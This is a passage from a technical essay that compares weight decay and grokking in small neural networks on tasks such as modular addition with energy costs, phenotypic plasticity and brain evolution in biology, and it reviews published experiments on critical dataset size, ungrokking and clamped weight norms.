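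The simulation matches the fossil record only partly. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but González-Forero chose the mix of social and solitary challenges for each species to fit those sizes. The paths between them are a more independent test. The path to modern humans resembles the fossil record fairly well, but the Neanderthal and *Homo heidelbergensis* brains reach full size too early. On the path to *Homo habilis*, brain mass swings implausibly between 400 g and almost 1 kg. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the answer relatively uncertain because it rests on a single model.

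The distinction between direct and total effects also applies to energy. If maintaining brain tissue takes more energy while everything else about the animal stays fixed, including her follicles, her fitness in the model doesn't change. If her development can respond, her fitness usually falls, though at some ages it rises. In contrast, a larger parameter directly raises the weight penalty, whatever happens to the rest of the network.

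An energy budget can still be restated as a penalty on each megajoule used. The penalty equals the number of additional offspring that an extra megajoule would allow under the best schedule. It changes with age and food supply, whereas researchers usually keep λ fixed.

### When flexible behavior pays

In González-Forero's models, food always depends on learned skill, so the models don't address when an inherited, inflexible rule would do better. Biologists study this question as part of phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behavior in different environments. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, organisms without constraints should evolve to be as plastic as possible all the time, even if the available cues are barely informative. The paper uses DeWitt and colleagues' division of constraints into limits and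 costs. A limit prevents a plastic organism from matching the best result of a fixed one, for instance because adjustment takes time, while a cost makes the plastic organism worse off even when its result is the same.

Suppose that insects live in the trees in half of all years and on the ground in the other half. A bird that always searches the trees gets a benefit of 10 in good years and 0 in the others, which averages 5. A bird that finds out each year where the insects are gets 8 every time, having lost 2 to the search. The simple rule uses 1 unit of energy and the learner uses 3. If the price is the benefit that each unit of energy could have brought elsewhere, the net results are:

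| Price per unit of energy | Simple rule | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The learner does better than the rule at a price of 1 and worse at a price of 2, with the switch at 1.5. The loss of 2 in the search is a limit, whereas the extra 2 units of energy are a cost.

The learner's advantage also depends on how much there is to learn. *The fitness value of information* (2010) measures the value of information by comparing an individual's average fitness when it makes the best use of the information with its average fitness without it. In this example, knowing where the insects are is worth 5 before any losses. If the insects were in the trees nine years out of ten, knowing their location would be worth only 1, and the rule would do better than learning even if using energy didn't reduce fitness. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value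 of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) also relates the value of information to how useful it is and what the animal loses by collecting it.

When two competitors perform equally well, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which one wins. If both birds got 8, the one that used 1 unit would win with any penalty per unit above zero, and a higher penalty would only widen its lead. Varma and colleagues' two-circuit model works this way, since λ cancels out of the ratio between the circuits. The original bird example is closer to Gning and Dohmatob's model, in which a higher λ can change the winner.

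Costs of plasticity have several sources. A plastic organism may need energy to collect information and extra machinery to sense its surroundings, such as the receptor proteins that some plants use to adjust their growth to the gas ethylene, an example from *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*. In *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, the cost takes a form very close to weight decay. Taking logarithms of its survival formula gives

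log survival = −½ × (mismatch with the environment / ω)² − ½ × (sum of plasticity alleles / ω_P)²

An allele is a variant of a gene, and each plasticity allele here has a numerical effect. The constants ω and ω_P set how steeply survival falls with mismatch and with plasticity, respectively. With its signs reversed, the formula is a measure of fit plus a squared penalty, with 1/ω_P² in place of λ. Like weight decay, the penalty applies even when the environment does not trigger the plastic response. But the formula sums the allele effects before squaring. Effects of 3 and −3 therefore cancel and add no penalty, whereas weight decay would penalize both parameters if their values were 3 and −3.

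The same source mentions two alternatives, a fixed cost for having any plasticity and a cost that depends on how strongly the organism expresses it. A squared cost is close to zero when plasticity is low, so it tends to reduce plasticity without removing it, whereas a fixed cost can make plasticity all or nothing.

Real costs of plasticity may be too low for these formulas to matter much. *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* notes that researchers have rarely found such costs, and that the ones they found were mild. In *Daphnia*, a genus of water fleas, genotypes with narrow and broad salt tolerance did not differ in transcription, protein length or energy production in a comparison covering more than 900 genes. Limits on plasticity may therefore explain more of the missing plasticity than its upkeep does.

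### Why cost can favor either special or general rules

According to *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, when only one form of a trait is ever optimal, selection acts against the machinery for switching between forms because it needs constant upkeep. The need for upkeep then favors a narrow, fixed rule, whereas weight decay in grokking favors the circuit that works for every sum. These results are compatible because which solution needs less upkeep depends on how many situations the organism or network has to handle.

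Suppose a general mechanism uses 60 units however many situations there are, and each situation's special rule uses 2. Special rules use fewer units in total for 10 situations (20 units) but more for 100 (200 units), and the two are equal at 60/2 = 30 situations. As long as both handle every situation equally well, this crossover doesn't depend on how heavily each unit is penalized. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size is the same kind of crossover, with training sums in place of situations.

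Organisms also reuse parts. *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms* describes the reuse of genetic material, for example in coding for several fingers, as a form of compression. An animal in a uniform environment may be well below the crossover, while a network with thousands of training sums is probably above it.

This explanation fails if the animal can ignore some situations. Suppose that 100 situations bring a total benefit of 100, but the 10 most common account for 90 of it. At a price of 1, special rules for those 10 give a net benefit of 90 − 20 = 70, and the general mechanism gives 100 − 60 = 40. The general mechanism wins only if the price is below 0.25, even though there are far more than 30 situations. Networks are less able to ignore cases, because with a small λ, ignoring training sums seldom saves enough parameter norm to offset the higher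 loss. A network's loss on a training sum is about 4.7 if it gives all 113 answers equal probability, against 0.005 if it gives the right answer a logit lead of 10.

It also fails if the general mechanism needs more units for each new situation. An animal may inherit the ability to learn but still has to learn each situation in its own lifetime. If that takes 1 unit per situation on top of the 60, the crossover moves from 30 situations to 60. If it takes 2 or more, special rules always need fewer units. They may also need fewer if they share parts, so that their total levels off below 60. If the situations have nothing in common, as when a network has to learn random answers, there may be no general rule to find.

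### Costs too small for selection to act on

With 31 situations, the general mechanism in this example saves 2 units out of 62. A weight penalty would still favor it, but natural selection might not. In a finite population, gene frequencies also change by chance, a process called genetic drift. Selection cannot reliably act on a fitness difference smaller than about 1/N_e, where N_e is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one, and it is usually much smaller than the number of living individuals.

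Ilker and Hinczewski (2018), in *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs*, tested a simple rule for turning energy into fitness:

fitness disadvantage ≈ extra energy used / total resting energy used per generation

They derived the rule from a growth model much like González-Forero's, in which an organism uses energy for upkeep and for building new mass. The exact formula multiplies the right-hand side by the natural logarithm of the number of offspring, which is 0.69 for a cell that divides in two. The rule was accurate to within 15% for single-celled organisms and to within a factor of ten for larger ones. The relative importance of upkeep and building depends on how fast the organism reproduces. For a cell that divides every hour, a 1% rise in the energy needed for upkeep matters about a hundredth as much as a 1% rise in the energy needed for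 building. For a cell that divides every 40 hours, the two have comparable effects.

*Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* applies the same reasoning to a single extra base pair of DNA that does nothing. Making it uses about 100 molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Building a bacterium the size of *E. coli* uses about 10 billion, so the disadvantage is about one in 100 million. This is just large enough for selection to act on in bacteria with an N_e of 100 million. The cells of many multicellular species are about 1,000 times larger, which reduces the disadvantage to one in 100 billion. With an N_e of a million, that is 100,000 times too small for selection to act on.

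Whole genes take more energy, but the pattern is similar. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) compared the energy cost of genes with the lifetime energy budget of cells across many species. In bacteria, the cost of a gene is usually large enough for selection to act on. In species with more complex cells and strong genetic drift, the cost is usually too small, so a gene can spread even if it brings no immediate benefit. Yeast is an intermediate case. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* reports an estimate that duplicating any yeast gene, and so doubling its output, uses enough extra energy for selection to act on.

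When two amino acids work equally well in a protein, natural selection can favor the one that takes less energy to make. Glycine takes about 12 ATP to make and tryptophan 71. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) estimates that using glycine instead of tryptophan at one position in an abundant *E. coli* protein saves about 0.002% of the cell's energy, enough for selection to act on once the effective population size (N_e) exceeds about 40,000. In *E. coli* and another bacterium, the average energy needed to make an amino acid is nearly 10% lower in the most abundant proteins than in the rarest. The difference is only 1% in yeast and 3% in a flour beetle. Smaller differences than in bacteria fit the theory, but yeast should show a larger difference than the beetle because its populations are larger.

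For vertebrates, Ilker and Hinczewski give an N_e of about 10,000, so selection can act on energy costs above roughly 0.01% of the total. In a human whose 1.4 kg brain uses 20% of the body's energy, that is the energy used by about 0.7 g of brain tissue. The rule is only approximate for large animals, but it implies that selection could easily act against an extra 50 g of useless brain, but not against a slightly wasteful arrangement of a few thousand neurons.

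Weight decay has no such threshold in the theories of Musat and of Boursier and colleagues, which leave out random noise. In these theories, a smaller λ only means that weight decay takes longer to have its effect. More generations do not make up for weak selection in the same way, because drift and new mutations continue for as long as selection does.

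## Training experiments that measure the cost of memorizing and generalizing circuits

In the mathematical models, the norm each solution needs is an assumption. Varma and colleagues, for example, chose to make the memorizing circuit in the two-circuit model need twice the norm of the generalizing one. They also measured both norms in trained networks and tested four predictions: one about the norms, two about what happens when a network loses part of its training data, and one about networks in which the two circuits need nearly equal norms. Most of their experiments trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using AdamW with a default λ of 1.

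### Isolating each circuit

A partly grokked network contains both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, and its parameters do not divide neatly between them. Varma and colleagues therefore trained networks that should contain only one of the two circuits.

To study memorization alone, they gave every training sum a random answer, so 50 + 80 might make 4 and 80 + 50 might make 91. No rule connects these answers, so the network has to store each one. They took the network's total parameter norm at the end of training as the norm needed to memorize.

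To get generalization alone, they trained networks on large sets of correct sums and checked that the cosine patterns of the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. A network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million in total. If it uses only the trigonometric method, these logits are a mixture of 56 cosine patterns, one for each possible frequency.

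Each run gave the size of the training set, the parameter norm and the logit on the right answer. Varying λ and the random seed, which fixes chance details such as the starting parameters, produced networks with many different norms. This made it possible to compare the norms of networks that produced similar logits, as measuring circuit efficiency requires.

### What one more example costs

Suppose a network has finished training on 1,000 sums and receives one more. Its weights need to change only if it gets the new sum wrong, and fitting that sum then takes a larger weight norm. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new sum wrong, while a generalizing circuit gets them all right. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that only memorizing would need a larger norm as the training set grew.

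As predicted, the norm of the memorizing networks at a given logit rose with the size of the training set, while the norm of the generalizing networks stayed constant. When the training set was small enough, some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. The two norms therefore cross at the critical dataset size.

The parameter norm needed to produce logits of a given size varied a great deal from seed to seed. Among the generalizing networks, this variation hid the tendency of higher norms to give higher logits, except when runs with the same seed and amount of data were compared. Varma and colleagues suspect that networks with different sets of frequencies use the same method but need different norms to produce the same logits. If so, the critical dataset size depends on the particular circuits a network finds as well as on the task.

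*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports a simpler measurement, the squared norm at the moment when a network has just memorized half of the addition table. This measurement can mislead because it depends on the history of the run. The average was 5,366 for modulo 53, with about 1,400 training sums, but only 3,207 for modulo 127, with about 8,060. This is probably because the larger table took about 1,090 steps to memorize instead of 250, so weight decay had longer to shrink the parameters. The same effect appeared among runs modulo 97, where the task did not change. One run memorized at step 1,200 instead of step 800, and its squared norm was 2,256 when the others had about 3,900. Varma and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks at the end of training and at equal logits.

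### Ungrokking

If networks generalize only because there is a lot to memorize, training them on less data should make them switch to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking.

The networks forgot the rule without training on a new task, which is a common cause of forgetting. They already got every remaining sum right, so they did not need to give up the rule to fit the data. Removing sums had changed the relative efficiency of the two circuits. As predicted, the fall in test accuracy was also sharp. Networks kept nearly all their test accuracy just above the critical dataset size and almost none well below it.

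This is some of the best evidence that weight decay can affect which solution a network ends up with when several perform equally well in training. The biological counterpart would be a lineage that moves to a simpler environment and loses a general ability because a few fixed habits now need less energy. Selection would not act directly against the ability, just as the network's loss does not penalize correct answers to test sums.

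However, a late loss of test accuracy doesn't by itself point to weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports one in networks trained for a very long time on their original data without weight decay (λ = 0). The authors call it "anti-grokking" and note that circuit efficiency does not predict it. The case for weight decay in ungrokking rests on ungrokking's link to dataset size.

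### A higher penalty, the same winner

To test their prediction that the critical dataset size does not depend on the weight decay strength λ, Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment at several values of λ and plotted final test accuracy against the number of remaining sums. The curves almost coincided. The same was true of most of the other tasks they tried, which included other modular arithmetic and combining permutations.

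*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also reports norms for its 40 runs with λ between 0.1 and 1, all of which grokked. These runs used half of the sums modulo 97. The norms below are calculated from the average squared norms:

| λ | Norm when the network has memorized | Norm after grokking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 | 44 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 31 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 24 | 3.3 |
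| 1.0 | 51 | 16 | 3.2 |

Raising λ tenfold cut the final norm by almost two thirds, but the networks still learned the rule. The larger penalty led to the same kind of solution with smaller parameters. This is a weaker test than ungrokking, because half of the table is far above the critical dataset size, so weight decay should strongly favor generalizing over memorizing.

In modular addition, the memorizing and generalizing circuits perform equally well on the training sums, so weight decay only breaks the tie between them, and the result is the same whether the penalty is weak or strong. In standard models of behavior and brain evolution, however, the option that uses less energy performs worse, so a high enough penalty on energy use can make it the better choice overall, as in the example of the two birds.

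If this explanation is right, λ should matter again once the tie is gone. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) removed the tie by corrupting some of the answers. In one set of runs, 35% of the training sums had random answers, so a network could fit everything only by learning the rule and memorizing the exceptions. Two-layer networks without weight decay did both, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on the corrupted training set and on the uncorrupted test set. With enough weight decay, training accuracy settled at about 65%, because the networks had stopped memorizing the exceptions and gave the true answers to those sums instead.

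Without weight decay, some neurons had wave-like weights and others did not. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the neurons without wave-like weights, accuracy on the corrupted sums fell and test accuracy stayed high. Deleting the wave-like neurons had the opposite effect. Weight decay turned nearly all the memorizing neurons into wave-like ones. At very high λ, the parameters of some networks collapsed after the networks had generalized, and those networks could no longer memorize or generalize.

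Here the network trades higher training error for a lower norm, as an animal might go without a rarely useful skill to save energy. The comparison with brain energy is therefore closer for corrupted data than for the clean sums that made grokking famous. The result also shows that a penalty can improve test accuracy by preventing the network from fitting training examples that would raise the norm too much. This helps only because those examples were wrong, and the same penalty would also remove true exceptions to a rule.

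### Semi-grokking

When the two circuits are almost equally efficient, the two-circuit model allows the network to end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both. A mixture would give middling test accuracy long after the network has fitted the training data, an outcome Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

The researchers looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs from random starting points, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. These sizes were slightly above their estimate of the critical size, because smaller datasets would have taken too long. They hoped that chance would make the circuits evenly matched in a few runs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one of their examples reached 83% test accuracy.

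Six runs are enough to show that the effect exists, but they may not have reached their final accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing completely. One run with 1,532 sums reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that it had developed a more efficient generalizing circuit, and guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have done the same with more time.

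Ungrokking gives better evidence that networks can mix the two circuits. At intermediate dataset sizes, networks that started with the rule lost only part of their test accuracy. As the number of sums grew, the ratio of the generalizing circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's logit rose steadily across six orders of magnitude. The two-circuit model predicts a gradual shift like this when κ is below 2, the range in which each circuit keeps some of the weight.

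This comparison needed both circuits in one network, so Varma and colleagues could not isolate them as before. Nobody had worked out how the memorizing circuit operates, so they treated all logits outside the 56 cosine patterns as memorization. But on training sums both circuits favor the right answer, and some of the memorized signal can resemble the cosine patterns, so the method tends to overstate generalization and understate memorization. In some semi-grokking runs it even assigned the memorizing circuit large negative logits for right answers. It also uses only the right answer's logit, although the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. The direction of the shift is more reliable than the size of the ratio.

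Later work gives some support to separating the circuits by frequency. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the training answers wrong, then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% wrong answers, the filtered network had nearly perfect test accuracy. The removed part mostly fitted the wrong answers and contributed little to test accuracy. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well. In these networks the same neuron often both memorizes and generalizes, so counting neurons would be a poor way to divide the cost. Because they filtered weights rather than logits, their result does not remove the bias in the earlier measurements.

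### How large is the critical dataset?

The estimate depends on where the network starts. In ungrokking, networks that had learned the rule fell to a final test accuracy of about 0.7 when trained further on 800 to 1,000 sums, while networks that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 sums to reach that accuracy. Both groups had the same task and the same penalty, so the dataset size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient cannot fully explain the results. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because a network's starting point and the course of training affect which circuits it finds.

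The lower estimate is probably closer to the point where the costs are equal. On the small datasets in the ungrokking experiments, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started at random, so the random starts had not reached the best available solutions. Weight decay can only favor solutions that training reaches, much as natural selection can only act on the variants that mutation and development supply.

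Shorter training runs give even higher estimates of the data needed to generalize. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks, trained for millions of epochs, generalized from fewer sums than the roughly 2,550 on which Nanda and colleagues' shorter runs failed. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) found that doubling the training data made generalization about four times as fast across 384 configurations of small networks. When training stops after a fixed number of steps, a network can therefore seem to have too little data to generalize when it only needs more training.

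Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) challenge the efficiency account in *When Data Falls Short*. They put the critical size at about 25% of the addition table, because their networks did not generalize from less within 15,000 to 30,000 epochs. They then took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained a new network on sums modulo 107 to imitate its output probabilities. The new network generalized from only 20% of the table, even without weight decay (λ = 0) and with a rising parameter norm. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is the main cause of grokking.

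The experiment shows that a network can reach a generalizing circuit without pressure from weight decay when another signal guides it. It is weaker evidence about which circuit is more efficient. The older network's probabilities contain more information than the answers alone, so the new network's task differed from the one in which a lookup table competes with the rule. Also, 20% of the table for modulo 107 is about 2,290 sums, more than some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed when trained much longer without such help.

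Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeated each experiment with several seeds on a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. One task was to compute a × b + c × d modulo 10 for four digits, which has 10,000 possible inputs. Four of ten runs generalized from 2,000 training examples, and all ten did from 3,000. Most runs ended with accuracy near chance or near perfect. These results reproduce the sharp threshold but not semi-grokking, although the runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs and would have missed anything that takes millions of epochs.

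Ootani also found that tiny disturbances could decide the outcome. Changing the number of processor threads reversed the result in 49 of 300 matched pairs of runs, even though it alters only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. The overall success rate barely changed. The critical dataset size is therefore better understood as a range in which the odds of success change than as an exact number. The threshold may not measure efficiency here, because the networks memorized only slightly before they generalized and Ootani did not compare the norms of separate circuits.

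### A few neurons grow while the rest shrink

A network's total norm can fall without every part of it shrinking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied a task with 40 inputs, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of three of the inputs, and the network has to learn which three. They trained a network with 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer on 1,000 examples, with λ = 0.01.

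Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered by removing those with the smallest incoming weights as long as the network's answers stayed the same. Before grokking, the network depended on a large share of its neurons. Afterward it needed only six in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These neurons were no larger than the others until shortly before grokking, when their norm grew rapidly while the norm of the remaining neurons slowly declined.

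This resembles an animal that enlarges one brain region while the rest of its brain gets smaller, but no fixed total forces the exchange. The networks also used more neurons than they needed. Merrill and colleagues describe a solution with four neurons, but none of their five runs found it. Weight decay penalizes the size of parameters, not the number of neurons, so a solution with fewer neurons but larger parameters doesn't necessarily incur a smaller penalty.

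Their experiment is weaker evidence for circuit efficiency than the measurements on modular addition, because they did not compare the norms that the two groups of neurons need for equal outputs. In all 15 runs on tasks of this kind in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the norm was higher at the end than when the network had just memorized its examples. Those networks generalized with no delay, so the results do not contradict the theory, but they show that learning a rule does not always lower the norm.

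Merrill and colleagues also found that the early network is "not exactly memorizing". Before grokking, their transformer trained on modular addition already got some test sums right. That share matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped, so a network that has stored 50 + 80 can apparently use the same entry for 80 + 50. Varma and colleagues used random answers, which don't allow entries to be shared, so their experiments may overstate the weight norm needed to memorize real sums. The error should be small near the critical size. With 1,000 training sums out of 12,769, only about 8% have their mirror image in the training set, and sharing entries would shrink the table of stored sums by about 4%.

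### Cost to learn and cost to keep

Parameter norm resembles a maintenance cost and doesn't measure how long a circuit takes to form. Song and Ye (2026) measured that time separately in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, so their work is closer to a study of acquisition cost.

They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime number. Like Varma and colleagues, they isolated memorization by using random answers, but they recorded the number of epochs it took instead of the norm. They compared this with the number of epochs a network of the same size needed to generalize on real division. Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize, so they showed no delay. As networks got larger, both times fell, but memorization time fell more steeply, until memorization came first and grokking appeared.

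Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed put the primes in almost the same order as the size at which consistent grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988. The crossing size was typically about 48% larger than the actual size. Song and Ye also extended their fitted curves to larger tables and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. That limit was too low, since they found five cases of consistent grokking at primes from 173 to 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199.

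Some small networks generalized at once even though they had room to memorize the whole training set, so a simple capacity limit does not explain these results. Weight norm alone does not explain them either. The rule's lower norm can explain why it survives, but not why a network memorizes first. A comparison that uses a single energy rate for brains and a single λ for networks misses this difference between learning a solution and maintaining it. González-Forero's brain model keeps the two apart by separating the energy used for learning from the energy used for memory.

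## Training experiments that change the penalty or fix the norm

Experimenters can intervene on weight decay by changing λ or by fixing the parameter norm. Changing λ shows how a network responds to the strength of the penalty, and is like changing how heavily energy use counts against a brain. If experimenters fix the norm instead, they can see whether the network has to reduce it at all before it can generalize. This is like setting a brain's energy use in advance, however heavily that use is penalized.

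### How λ changes the wait

Within limits, a stronger penalty makes networks generalize sooner. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained Nanda and colleagues' transformer at many values of λ and found that the time to generalize was roughly proportional to 1/λ, as the theories of slow drift predict. Kataria later found that the time was proportional to λ^−0.64 across 384 configurations, so a tenfold increase in λ cut it by a factor of about 4.4. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found a steeper relationship in one-layer transformers, with time proportional to λ^−1.26.

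Kataria's exponent probably understates the effect of λ, because the fit leaves out the slowest runs, which were most common at low λ. These are the runs that had not generalized by step 150,000. Kataria also trained only one network per configuration. The fitted formula includes network width, amount of data and step size as well as λ, and it explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

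Fewer than 60% of Kataria's networks grokked at λ = 0.1, but nearly all did at λ = 1 and above. Kataria conjectures that below a λ of about 1, the memorized solution is stable and generalization stays suppressed however long training lasts. Kataria's runs stopped at step 150,000, so they cannot establish this. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained transformers for up to 400,000 steps. All three of their runs at λ = 0.1 generalized, after an average delay of about 203,000 steps.

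### When λ is too large

Ootani's transformer with 11,856 parameters grokked most often at an intermediate λ. On addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 sums used for training, the share of runs that grokked was 20% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. The difference between 20% and 27% is well within the noise, but the rise to 90% and the fall to 0% are not. At λ = 1, the best test accuracy averaged 2%. A network that always answered with the same digit would get about 10%, so these networks had probably learned almost nothing about the task.

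Manir and Rupa found a similar pattern on addition modulo 97, with three runs at each λ. They trained a plain four-layer network with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, and a transformer with AdamW:

| Network | λ | Runs that grokked | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Four-layer | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Four-layer | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
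| Four-layer | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
| Four-layer | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| Four-layer | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never memorized |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 203,000 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

They describe the useful range of λ as narrow. That is true of the four-layer network, which failed at twice its best λ, but the transformer generalized over a fiftyfold range, and the sweep did not go high enough to find the upper limit. The transformer's optimum appeared to be λ = 5 until more runs were added. Over five runs, the average delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 5 and λ = 1.

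The effect of a given weight decay λ depends on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent, updates become tiny once a network fits its data, so even a small λ has a noticeable effect. AdamW rescales the updates to keep them fairly large, so λ has to be much larger to have a similar effect.

At high λ, the four-layer network could not even fit its training sums, so its failures were not just slow generalization. Weight decay can trade off against performance at high λ, but a rough calculation suggests that the network failed at values well below those at which a smaller norm would justify a worse fit. When it grokked at λ = 0.001, its parameters had a root-mean-square size of 0.0225. With about 1.15 million parameters, that gives a squared norm of about 580 and a penalty term of 0.29. At λ = 0.002, the same parameters would have a penalty of 0.58. A network with every parameter at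 zero would have no penalty, but it would give all 97 answers the same probability, for a loss of 4.6.

The trained network would therefore still have had by far the lower total loss at λ = 0.002. Training never reached it, probably because the gradient on a parameter in one layer depends on the size of the parameters in the other layers. If weight decay makes all of them small early on, the gradient from the training data becomes too small to make them grow again. The biological counterpart would be a lineage in which a much larger brain would make up for the energy it used, but the first small enlargement would not. In González-Forero's model, by contrast, when memory takes too much energy, the best schedule itself changes to one with hardly any brain growth.

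None of these sweeps shows a stronger penalty moving a network from one successful solution to another. This fits Varma and colleagues' finding that the critical dataset size does not depend on λ. Ootani's successful runs at λ = 0 raise a separate problem, because they had no penalty that could have selected the solution.

### The idea of a critical norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues proposed that grokking depends on the norm reaching a suitable value. They trained networks, rescaling the parameters to a chosen norm after every step, and plotted the losses against that norm. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit its training data while test loss is still high, then generalize later as weight decay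 slowly reduces the norm.

They used this idea to produce grokking on images of handwritten digits, where it does not normally occur. When they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting parameters, test accuracy improved long after training accuracy. They also nearly eliminated grokking in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. They held its norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, and training and test accuracy rose almost together. The norm therefore does not have to fall during training if it is low from the start.

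That left open whether a network held at a high norm would ever generalize. Truong and colleagues froze the norm of three networks at the point of memorization in their first-passage experiments. None of the three grokked, although all three unfrozen controls did. Truong and colleagues concluded that the norm has to fall. However, the frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the norm of about 48 at which their other networks generalized.

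### Holding the norm fixed

A more detailed experiment from the same group contradicts that conclusion. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the sums modulo 59, with λ = 1. Without intervention, the norm rose during memorization and then fell, and the network generalized when the norm reached about 54.6. This natural norm varied by only 1 to 2% when the share of sums used for training ranged from 30 to 65%.

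They then repeated the training with a clamp. After every step from a fixed point early in training, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor that returned the norm to a chosen multiple of its natural value. Each clamped run had the same starting parameters, the same training sums and the same early history as an unclamped control, so any difference came from the clamp. With 16 runs per setting, the median number of steps to generalize was:

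| Norm held at | Step size 0.001 | Step size 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × natural | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × natural | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × natural | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × natural | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm in this experiment. At 1.30 times the natural norm and the smaller step size, a few runs had not generalized by the 30,000-step limit, so the figure of 27,925 is slightly too low. When Truong and colleagues repeated that setting with a limit of 160,000 steps, all 12 runs generalized. None of the original runs at that setting had generalized before step 20,000. The group had earlier used a limit of 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. The frozen networks in the first-passage experiments may also have only needed more time.

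In a finer sweep, the time increased almost exponentially with the norm. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the natural norm, it was proportional to e^(7.64ρ), where ρ is the multiple, so each additional tenth of the natural norm made the time about 2.1 times as long. The curve flattened at 1.30. The coefficient of ρ was similar for four moduli from 41 to 71, ranging from 7.1 to 7.9.

The effect required a sustained clamp. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once and then released it, training soon brought it back, and the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of the control. Unclamped runs with stronger weight decay (higher λ) sped up generalization at least as much as clamping the norm at a low value, but no λ they tried reproduced the slow runs at high norms.

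One result limits the claim that networks generalize at any norm. At the smallest modulus, 31, networks held at 0.85 times their natural norm memorized the training sums, but their test accuracy rose only slowly and they did not grok in the time allowed. Below some minimum, the norm may be too small for an efficient solution to form.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, also reran two of the high-norm settings with more precise arithmetic. At 1.15 times the natural norm, the results agreed. At 1.25, the original networks generalized after about 25,000 steps, while the more precise ones still had not after 60,000. At high norms, the probability of a right answer can come so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Truong concludes that these rounding errors made the original networks generalize sooner than they otherwise would have. The evidence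 is therefore solid up to about 1.15 times the natural norm and doubtful above that.

Truong also measured how much the natural decline in the norm contributes by continuing to train the same partly trained network in four ways. For addition modulo 59, the network took a median of 4,225 more steps to generalize when the norm was free to fall and 7,200 when it was held constant. Holding the norm 15% higher increased this to 24,162 steps, and lowering it by a similar amount reduced it to 1,525. All four versions generalized in all 12 runs, so these networks did not need the falling norm to grok, although it speeds up grokking.

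### Is it the norm or the size of the updates?

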